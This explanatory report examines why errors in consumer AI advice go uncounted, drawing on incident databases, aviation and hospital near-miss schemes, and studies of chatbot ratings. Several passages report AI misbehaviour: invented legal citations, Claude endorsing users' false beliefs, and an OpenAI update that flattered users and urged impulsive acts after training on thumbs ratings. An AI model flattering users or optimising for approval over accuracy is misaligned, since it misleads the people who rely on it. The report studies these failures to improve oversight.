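Companies know far more about their own failures than journalists do, so compulsory reporting could in principle reveal failures that the press misses. It would capture harmless errors only if the definition of an incident included them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions.

| Definition | What it covers | Would it include a harmless error in advice? |
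| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Direct or indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| OECD, "AI hazard" | An event that could plausibly lead to such harm | Yes, if the error could do harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | No, unless it also breached such a duty |
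| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of an advanced model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | No |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes, if it came close to harm and someone made it public |
| AIAAIC | A public event that causes or could cause harm | Yes, if someone made it public |

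The OECD definition of a hazard would cover the case of the father whose pharmacist stopped him from giving his child a dangerous dose of fever medicine. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm if a newspaper wrote about it, but neither the European nor the Californian law would require a report. If the child had died, the death would meet the European definition, but a single death from a wrong dose would fall outside the Californian one, which covers deaths only in the special circumstances in the table.

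Even the broad definitions leave some cases out. The AI Incident Database turned down a story about altered street signs that could fool image-recognition software, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It files such reports separately as "issues", and would probably do the same with a log full of wrong answers that nobody followed. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes even a dangerous error if only the deployer knows about it.

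Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these deadlines from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

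California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish the reports, so outside researchers may never see them.

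Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests a reason in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. A written account of what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the companies that understand a failure best have a reason not to describe it. He had hoped that companies would share their own incident records, but eight years later they had not done so on the scale he wanted. Many do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being called incident reports. He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incident terms and set out a path to federal reporting.

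### Estimating the total from two lists

If the databases miss most events, a statistical method called *capture-recapture* might show how many they miss. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Epidemiologists use it with overlapping lists of patients.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents of some kind and another lists 150, with 60 on both. The first database has caught 60 of the 150 incidents in the second, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should have caught about 40% of the total too, which makes the total 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The general formula is:

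total ≈ (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both lists

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so an estimated total of 500 would leave 210 on neither list. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580.

This calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That assumption fails when both databases draw on the same news. Suppose there are 500 incidents, of which 100 made headlines and 400 got a paragraph in a local paper. Each database lists 80 of the headline incidents. The first also lists 120 of the obscure ones and the second 70, so the lists still have 200 and 150 entries. If each database finds incidents independently within the two groups, they will share about 64 headline incidents and 21 obscure ones. With an overlap of 85, the formula gives an estimate of 353 incidents, nearly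 a third below the true total.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. The OECD's software can split one incident across several entries, and the AI Incident Database sometimes groups several events under one title, so an analyst can easily miss a case that appears in both. If the analyst misses 20 of the 60 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 500 to 750.

Even with independent lists and perfect matching, the estimate would leave out events that had no chance of being listed. Suppose that 10,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 500 of them. Two databases that sample the newspapers independently would give an estimate of about 500. The estimate would be the same if a million incidents had happened and newspapers had still covered 500. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still cannot estimate how many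 events had no chance of appearing on any list.

The 5,880 no-harm events in the invented system are of this kind, because nobody noticed them. Health records and surveys can reveal some harms that the press ignores, but they would miss these events too.

### Assuming a reporting fraction

Another approach is to estimate the total from a range of guesses about the unknown reporting fraction. If a database has 12 genuine entries and captures between one event in a hundred and one in a million, the true total lies between 1,200 and 12 million. This estimate is valid if the real fraction lies within the assumed range, but it has little practical use because a deployer with 1,200 bad answers is in a very different position from one with 12 million. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of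 10,000.

Missing reports also make it hard to tell which kinds of event are most common. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database favours highly visible events, and recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski that makes no assumption about the unrecorded ones. Suppose 30% of recorded incidents are severe and half of all incidents go unrecorded. Severe recorded incidents then make up 15% of all incidents, and severe unrecorded ones could make up anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the true share of severe incidents is between 15% and 65%. If 99% of incidents go unrecorded, the true share is between 0.3% and 99.3%.

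Only extra information can narrow these ranges. A hospital can check its incident reports against patients' charts to see what share of incidents the reports capture, but a public database has no such records. For AI advice, the closest equivalent to the charts is the deployer's record of conversations.

### Invented citations in court

In some settings, people do find the errors. In 2023, lawyers in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the opposing lawyers and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it listed several hundred, many of them involving people who had no lawyer.

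An invented citation in a court filing can be discovered even if it harms no one. The other side has a strong reason to check it and can usually confirm whether it is real with a quick search. The judge may check it too, and written rulings are often public.

Charlotin's list still doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI. If a lawyer spots a fake case and deletes it before filing, that near miss will never appear on the list, and a busy judge may ignore a bad citation without mentioning it. The list could grow because more people are using AI, because opponents are checking more carefully, or both. It also covers a kind of error that is unusually easy to check. Whether a case exists is a matter of fact, while it may take an expert to see that a real case doesn't support the argument.

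Most people who ask a chatbot for legal advice never go to court. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her deadline to challenge an eviction notice is a week later than it really is, the only person who knows the correct date may be her landlord, who benefits if she misses it.

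## Near-miss reporting in medicine

Often only the person who made or caught an error knows about it. Near-miss reporting schemes encourage that person to describe it before the same error hurts someone. Hospitals borrowed the idea from aviation, which adopted it after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented.

### The aviation scheme

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots about the incident, but the industry had no system for telling pilots at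 other airlines.

In May 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme that asked pilots to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that the FAA therefore brought in NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, as a neutral third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million.

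NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how pilots who report a mistake can avoid a penalty. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence are excluded. Under a separate regulation, summarised in the FAA's *Business Rules*, the agency cannot use the reports themselves to punish anyone, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

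Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes a fixable hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is responsible. They may phone the reporter to clear up details. Then they remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the top of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Fewer than one report in five goes into the public database. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, prints excerpts so that other pilots can learn from them.

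Some alerts lead to quick repairs. In 2023, Los Angeles airport responded to one by promising to enlarge an X painted on pavement and move it nearer the runway, so that crews would not think the pavement was in use. After another alert, the FAA found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

The reporter's own account is often the most useful part of a report. One of the 50 drone reports in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) comes from a hobbyist who flew over a restricted area. A table of incidents would list this only as an airspace violation, but the pilot describes three problems that someone could fix: the app for checking restrictions no longer worked, its link to the FAA's website led to an error page, and the chart the pilot used instead did not mark the area.

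### What medicine borrowed

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, cite estimates that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported. Hospitals discussed their failures in settings such as conferences on deaths and complications, but Barach and Small thought these meetings focused too much on individual mistakes and suffered from hindsight bias. They looked for a better model in other industries, reviewing 25 reporting systems, including some in nuclear power and petrochemicals, and interviewing people who ran them.

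Barach and Small describe 12 of these systems in detail. All 12 encouraged reporters to tell the story in their own words, and most sent feedback to the people they served. Ten were confidential and two were anonymous. In a confidential scheme, the analysts know who sent the report and can ask questions before they delete the name. They can't question an anonymous reporter, and the report may be less reliable. Barach and Small still see a case for anonymity in a new scheme until staff trust it and see results.

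Staff have many reasons not to report near misses, including the extra work, the risk of reprisals and doubt that anyone will act on the report. Barach and Small therefore recommend as much immunity as is practical, an easy form, analysis by independent experts who know the work, quick feedback and lasting support from senior management. They also note that reporting in aviation has dropped noticeably when relations between the parties have worsened.

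The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) turns these ideas into a seven-step process for hospitals. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong vial because its label looks almost the same as the right vial's, but notices the mistake before giving the injection.

1. **Detection.** The nurse spends a few minutes on a form that asks what happened, why, and how bad it could have been.
2. **Selection.** Safety staff decide whether the report deserves a full analysis. They favour surprising or potentially fatal errors over ones they have seen many times.
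3. **Description.** They set out the sequence of events, including what made the nurse look again.
4. **Classification.** They label each cause, such as similar packaging, from a standard list.
5. **Computation.** Every few months they look for causes that recur across many reports.
6. **Interpretation and implementation.** Managers choose a remedy, such as storing the two drugs on different shelves.
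7. **Evaluation.** Staff check whether the same cause turns up less often in later reports.

The nurse should get an acknowledgement within 24 hours and hear later what the hospital changed. The third step also gives the hospital an account of a safeguard that worked, which an injury report rarely provides. The last step is weaker than it looks, because fewer reports about similar vials could mean either that there are fewer mix-ups or that nurses have grown tired of reporting them.

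Medical writers generally use "near miss" to include lucky escapes, so these schemes also accept what Wald and Shojania call no-harm events. They all rest on the assumption that harmless errors have the same causes as harmful ones. The Institute of Medicine points out that nobody had firmly established this in health care. Railway research did find similar causes, but that does not settle the question for hospitals, and a study of medication errors found a difference. Staff were more likely to give a modest overdose than a massive one, so modest overdoses more often did harm. The underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drug, was similar for both. A hospital that studied only the errors its staff caught would learn about that shared cause, but its sample would contain too few of the plausible mistakes that staff tend to miss.

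### NASA's warning about rates

NASA warns users of its data that, because people choose whether to report, the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common it is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, but it does not know whether these are most such cases or a small fraction. Near collisions may look more frequent in one area than in another simply because pilots there know more about the reporting scheme. A count of reports gives only the minimum number of cases, and NASA considers the written accounts far more valuable. The FAA also generally advises against using the data to identify trends, but recommends them for finding hazards.

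The number of reports the scheme receives is not a reliable measure of how dangerous flying is. It received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month by 2023, although flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The annual total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic kept so many aircraft on the ground. Immunity persuades people to report but also distorts what they report, because it gives pilots who have broken a rule a personal reason to file that pilots who merely notice a confusing sign don't have.

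NASA once interviewed a sample of pilots by telephone. A National Academies committee found that the way NASA chose the sample had introduced biases, and that a substantial share of the answers were implausibly large. Drawing a sample is therefore not enough if the list it is drawn from is incomplete or the people on it cannot give accurate figures.

### How much hospital systems miss

Hospitals can check their reporting systems against patients' records, and the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done so twice. Both times, it took cases of harm that reviewers had already found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded those cases.

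HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) surveyed 189 hospitals about patients discharged in October 2008. Every hospital had an incident reporting system, but these systems captured only an estimated 14% of the harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) followed up patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and 154 hospitals supplied information on 266 of those events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

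| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems checked | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Harm events captured | 14% | 35% |
| Harm events not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None given | 16% |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Investigations or reports that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

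Hospitals are known to have captured 94 of the events, or 35%. They did not capture 49%, and investigators could not tell for the remaining 16%. The 35% is more than twice the 2012 figure, but this does not show that staff had become more than twice as willing to report. The 2012 figure covered only incident reports, while hospitals most often found the 94 events through medical record reviews (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

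Staff failed to report harm for similar reasons in both studies. In the 2012 study, administrators said 61% of all harm events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not this time. In the 2025 study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications. About one in six missed events were of a kind the hospital did not routinely report. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that a further 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and that several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. Yet hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

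A legal duty to report didn't solve the problem either. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 to outside groups. So only 12 of the 266 harm events are known to have been reported outside the hospital. An earlier HHS OIG study, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*, traced most missing state reports to hospitals that had not identified the event, and a company likewise can't report an error it hasn't noticed.

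The true level of harm barely changed between the two studies. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm at 27% in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. But a hospital that raised its capture rate from 14% to 35% over that time would have more than twice as many events on file.

These figures all concern harm, which someone can notice because a patient is injured. Reporting systems probably capture an even smaller share of harmless errors. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, and a partner have collected more than 5 million reports. Mueller writes in *What is Near-Miss Reporting?* that two thirds of them described events that reached the patient and only 15% were labelled "near miss", even though near misses are thought to be at least ten times as common. If that is right, staff were roughly 45 times as likely to report an event that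 reached the patient as a near miss.

### Reading the records instead

To measure how often patients are harmed, researchers now rely on medical records. Reading every page takes doctors and nurses a long time, so many researchers use a *trigger tool*, a list of clues that something may have gone wrong. For example, if a chart shows that a patient received naloxone, an antidote to opioids, an earlier dose of morphine may have been too high. Other triggers include an abnormal laboratory result and a sudden order to stop a drug.

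A trigger is only a reason to look further. Under the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool, two or three trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, review a discharged patient's chart. When they find a trigger, they investigate whether the patient was harmed and how badly. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times ...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared this tool with two common alternatives, hospital reporting systems and a set of government indicators based on automatic searches of discharge codes. The study used a random sample of 795 adult patient records from three large US hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had strong safety programmes, so their reporting systems should have been better than most.

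| Method | Harm events found, out of 393 |
| --- | --- |
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 |
| Automated safety indicators | 35 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 |

Voluntary reports captured about 1% of the harm and none of the 22 most serious events, in which patients died or needed treatment to keep them alive. At one hospital, Classen and colleagues compared the methods against a separate team's review of everything available about the same patients. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the harmed patients and raised no false alarms, while the hospital's voluntary reports identified none of those patients.

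Harm occurred in 33.2% of admissions. Because the researchers sampled records at random, they could estimate the rate for these three hospitals to within roughly three percentage points. The triggers only saved reading time and did not make that estimate possible. The four voluntary reports cannot support a similar estimate.

The tool's maker paid for part of the study, and all the authors had ties to the maker. Even the fullest review could find only what someone had written down. The result also depends heavily on how adverse events are defined. Classen and colleagues counted temporary injuries, whether or not anyone could have prevented them, while two older American studies with stricter definitions found adverse events in fewer than 5% of cases.

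Their figure is therefore a rate of harm, which includes injuries from sound treatment and leaves out errors that hurt nobody. A patient who tolerates a double dose needs no antidote, so the chart contains no trigger. The Institute of Medicine observed in 2004 that computer searches for such signals had worked less well for near misses than for adverse events, though it hoped that newer equipment would help. Some infusion pumps, for example, record exactly what the operator tried to do.

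### Applying this to consumer AI advice

A hospital reporting scheme depends on witnesses who know what should have happened. In the 2012 study, nurses filed most of the reports, usually about things they noticed during routine care. A nurse can recognize the wrong vial, but people usually ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Even the drone pilot, who was a flight instructor, learned of the restricted area only when police arrived.

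The Institute of Medicine called patients an underused source of reports, giving the example of someone who refuses a pill because it looks different from the usual one. But it warned that many patients lack the knowledge to help. The same is true of AI users. Someone who has taken a drug for years may spot a wrong dose in an AI's answer, but someone asking about an unfamiliar tax rule has nothing to compare the answer with.

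Immunity would not encourage users to report, because they have done nothing wrong. In aviation, the person who made the mistake reports it and gains protection. With AI advice, the witness is a member of the public and the legal risk falls mainly on the deployer. Users could still report out of concern for others, a motive Barach and Small list for medical staff, but they would first have to know there was an error.

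Pharmacists, doctors and accountants who correct a chatbot's advice are better placed to report it. They could use a short form to tell a deployer that someone had set out to follow a wrong answer, and how they caught it. The conversation alone would rarely show either. But these reports would share the bias in the medication study. A pharmacist is likely to stop a dose ten times too high, but may never hear about one that is 50% too high.

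A deployer that keeps its conversations has better evidence than a hospital in one respect. It has the exact words of each question and answer, so its records include errors that nobody has noticed. Hospital staff leave the mistakes they don't notice out of a patient's chart. NASA relies on people's memories and does not investigate whether their accounts are accurate.

A conversation log usually doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards. A hospital chart records the antidote and the extra night in hospital, while a conversation typically ends when the user closes the app. Hospitals therefore know more about outcomes than about errors, and the reverse is true of AI deployers. Most hospital triggers are signs of what happened to the patient after the error, so they will need adapting for use on conversations.

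### Legal protection

In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals some legal protection when they study their own mistakes. It protects reports and investigations that a provider sends to a patient safety organisation, such as ECRI's. Mueller notes an exception for events that the provider must report to a state or an accreditor, but the hospital's own deliberations about those events stay protected.

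Consumer AI advice has no clear counterpart to these protections. The 2005 Act was written for health care, and the FAA's waiver applies to people who break aviation rules. If a deployer's reviewers discover that its chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine, and a child is hurt before engineers correct it, the company's own files will show that it knew about the error. A competitor that never checked its chatbot's answers would have no such record, although those answers may be just as bad.

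This gives companies a reason not to look for errors, but not looking offers only limited protection, because the conversations still exist and a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to obtain them. A law could protect internal studies of harmless errors while still allowing lawsuits over injuries, much as the aviation scheme excludes accidents. Critics could fairly object that this would let companies hide what they know about dangerous products. The strength of that objection would depend on how much companies had to disclose in exchange.

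A company that looks for near misses may still keep the results to itself. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* warns that fear of liability can distort an internal investigation, and that organisations may suppress findings that embarrass them or help a competitor. In the 1974 case, the airline had done its internal reporting well but warned only its own pilots. If one chatbot confuses two strengths of a children's medicine, other chatbots may make the same mistake, but their deployers have no routine way to find out.

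No near-miss scheme for AI seems to have come into wide use by late 2026, though a small or very recent one could have escaped notice. In a July survey, Sidhu and colleagues contrast AI with older high-risk industries, where such schemes are a formal part of detecting problems. In April, NASA listed fields that had followed its example, including railways, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity, but not AI. Companies can adopt such schemes partly out of self-interest, as the nuclear industry did. Barach and Small describe how, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, fear that one disaster would damage every operator overcame objections to reporting close calls.

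### What reports are good for

The administrators in the 2012 study acknowledged that incident reports gave an incomplete picture of how often patients were harmed, but kept using them because they valued what staff had to say. A deployer could reasonably take the same view. Reports can explain why an error happened and reveal a kind of failure that no one had thought to look for. They remain useful alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

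A single report can be enough to find similar errors. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a customer came in with a dose in teaspoons that should have been in millilitres. The deployer can find the conversation, confirm the mistake and search its records for other answers that confuse the two units. NASA cannot do this with a pilot's report, because it does not have recordings of every flight.

But the deployer should not treat the number of such reports as a measure of its error rate. For the invented system with 40,000 errors, 50 valid reports would cover about one error in 800, and the deployer could not work out that fraction from the reports alone.

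## What user ratings and complaints reveal

Most chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and pressing one takes far less effort than filling in a report form. Deployers therefore collect many more ratings than reports. The share of thumbs-down reflects only the opinions of the few users who press a button, many of whom cannot know whether the answer was right, so it is not an error rate.

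### The signals users give

*Explicit feedback* is a user's deliberate judgment of an answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star rating or a complaint to customer support. Complaints are rarer than thumbs ratings because users have to find out where to send them and describe the problem. They are also more informative, and some arrive after the user has learned how things turned out. Users usually give a thumbs rating within minutes, before they have acted on the advice by, for example, taking a medicine or filing a tax return.

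Few users rate AI responses or complain about them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 2% of them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users give such ratings. It also cites evidence that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied, so a deployer can't solve the problem by constantly asking everyone.

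*Implicit feedback* is what users reveal without setting out to rate anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts it into five kinds: rephrasing the question, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, asking for something the answer left out, and praising the answer. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, though praise was rare. In the Google study, software found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

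These signals are hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to detect feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but a rephrased question would still be ambiguous, because the first answer may have been wrong or the question may have been unclear. Even praise can mislead, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with improper requests.

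Other signals come from what users do with an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as much. People often copy facts and rarely copy casual conversation, so copying could fall just because users started asking different questions. Chang and colleagues tracked mouse movements and used webcams to track where people looked. With this data, predictions of which of two answers a person preferred were 64% accurate, up from 55%. But the participants were paid online workers reading about topics they didn't know well, so their preferences are weak evidence of which answer was correct.

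The most useful implicit signal may be a message from a user who returns days later to say that the pharmacist disagreed. From that message, a reviewer can learn that the advice was probably wrong, that the user set out to follow it, and who caught the error. But many people never send a second message. About a third of the conversations in the Google study consisted of a single request.

### Noticing an error and saying so

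An error lowers a deployer's ratings only if the user notices it and reports it. More convenient feedback buttons can make reporting easier, but they don't help users notice errors.

Users are often poor at noticing errors in AI advice. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were correct. Correct answers received an average score of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The difference was statistically reliable but far too small to help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, explains why medical advice is especially hard to judge. Laypeople are not trained to interpret symptoms or weigh possible diagnoses against each other, so they have little to check a recommendation against.

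Some training helps users notice errors, but not enough. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested Indian community health workers on clear-cut cases. The workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. When the chatbot presented itself as Health-Dept-Bot, they still trusted 90.5% of correct answers but followed only 9.1% of incorrect ones. The share of errors that users notice therefore depends partly on the chatbot's design, and a redesign could change it suddenly.

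Users who notice a problem may still not report it. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant's false claims persuaded people less easily than its true ones. Yet unless someone confirmed that the claims were false, people trusted the misleading assistant as much as other participants trusted a helpful one. One explanation the paper offers is that people were confident enough to keep their own view, but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Such a user could easily ignore a doubtful answer without pressing thumbs-down.

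### An example in which users like more errors than they dislike

Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployer handles 100,000 advice conversations and 4,000 of the answers are wrong. Users notice one in ten of these errors. Another 4,800 answers are correct but displease the user, perhaps because they are too long or contain unwelcome news. Dissatisfied users leave a rating 5% of the time, and satisfied users 1% of the time.

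| Type of answer | Conversations | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the user doesn't notice | 3,600 | 0 | 36 |
| Sound, but the user is displeased | 4,800 | 240 | 0 |
| Sound, and the user is satisfied | 91,200 | 0 | 912 |
| Total | 100,000 | 260 | 948 |

The deployer receives 1,208 ratings, of which 260 (21.5%) are negative. The true error rate is 4%, so a manager who treated the share of negative ratings as the error rate would overestimate it more than fivefold.

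The ratings are also a poor guide to improving the system. Users liked 36 errors and disliked only 20, so a deployer that trained its system on these ratings would reward more errors than it punished. Engineers who tried to fix the causes of the thumbs-down ratings would spend most of their time on the 240 sound answers that users disliked.

Still, negative ratings are a reasonable place to look for errors. One in 13 negatively rated conversations contains an error, compared with one in 25 conversations overall, so a reviewer who reads only those will find errors almost twice as fast. But users could recognise all 20 of the errors in that group. If users spot a wrong opening time more readily than a wrong dose, most dose errors will be in conversations with a thumbs-up or, far more often, no rating at all.

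### How users rated conversations that misled them

User ratings of a real chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In such conversations, the user might come away believing something false, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or let Claude make personal decisions that depend on the user's values.

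The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. It usually arose because Claude endorsed what the user already believed, and seldom because Claude made something up. The model also detected signs that distortion had actually happened, with signs of false belief in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, since a person who follows bad guidance may never come back to say so.

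The ratings analysis used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, which was the baseline for comparison.

| Kind of distortion | Ratings when there was a moderate or severe risk | Ratings when there were signs it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
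| Moral judgments that are not the user's own | Above the baseline | Well below it |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | Above the baseline | Well below it |

The low ratings in the last column are partly a result of the study's definitions. A newly formed false belief counted even if the user was delighted with it. The other two kinds counted only if the user also expressed something like regret, so those users had by definition noticed a problem. Users who had unknowingly come to believe something false gave better ratings than average.

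These ratings do not prove that people prefer to be misled, because users chose whether to leave one and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Many of the flagged conversations also concerned relationships or personal beliefs, where errors are harder to define than in a question about a drug dose. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

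A deployer that tracks only satisfaction can also miss a rise in risk over time. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, while the share of conversations in the same data with a moderate or severe risk of distortion also rose. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch. OpenAI concluded that user feedback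 can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse, although it still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong.

### Correcting for who responds

Statisticians have long had to deal with surveys that some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, adapt their methods to chatbot ratings. The procedure has three steps:

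1. Software sorts all the conversations, rated and unrated, into groups by topic.
2. A statistical model estimates, for each topic, how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating, and from that what share of all users were satisfied.
3. The deployer averages the topics according to their share of all conversations, not their share of the ratings.

The third step corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings. Suppose half of all conversations are about recipes, where 90% of users are satisfied and 1% leave a rating, and half are about tax, where 60% are satisfied and 4% leave a rating. Tax supplies four fifths of the ratings, so the raw share of thumbs-up is 66%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations raises the estimate to 75%, which matches the true share of satisfied users.

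That works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same topic are equally likely to respond. Usually they aren't. For any one topic,

thumbs-up per conversation = s × a

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of users who are satisfied, a is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The deployer can observe the two quantities on the left, but there are three unknowns on the right. In the example with 1,208 ratings, the true values are s = 94.8%, a = 1% and b = 5%. The same ratings would result if only half of users were satisfied, with a = 1.9% and b = 0.52%. More ratings would not help the deployer to choose between these explanations.

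The ratings of Claude are ambiguous in the same way. If dissatisfied users were as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the 79.8% figure would mean that about 80% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely, it would mean that about 95% were satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan resolve the ambiguity by adding outside knowledge about how people use the buttons. In their preferred model, they start by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to, with wide margins around both figures. They assume nothing specific about how good the answers are.

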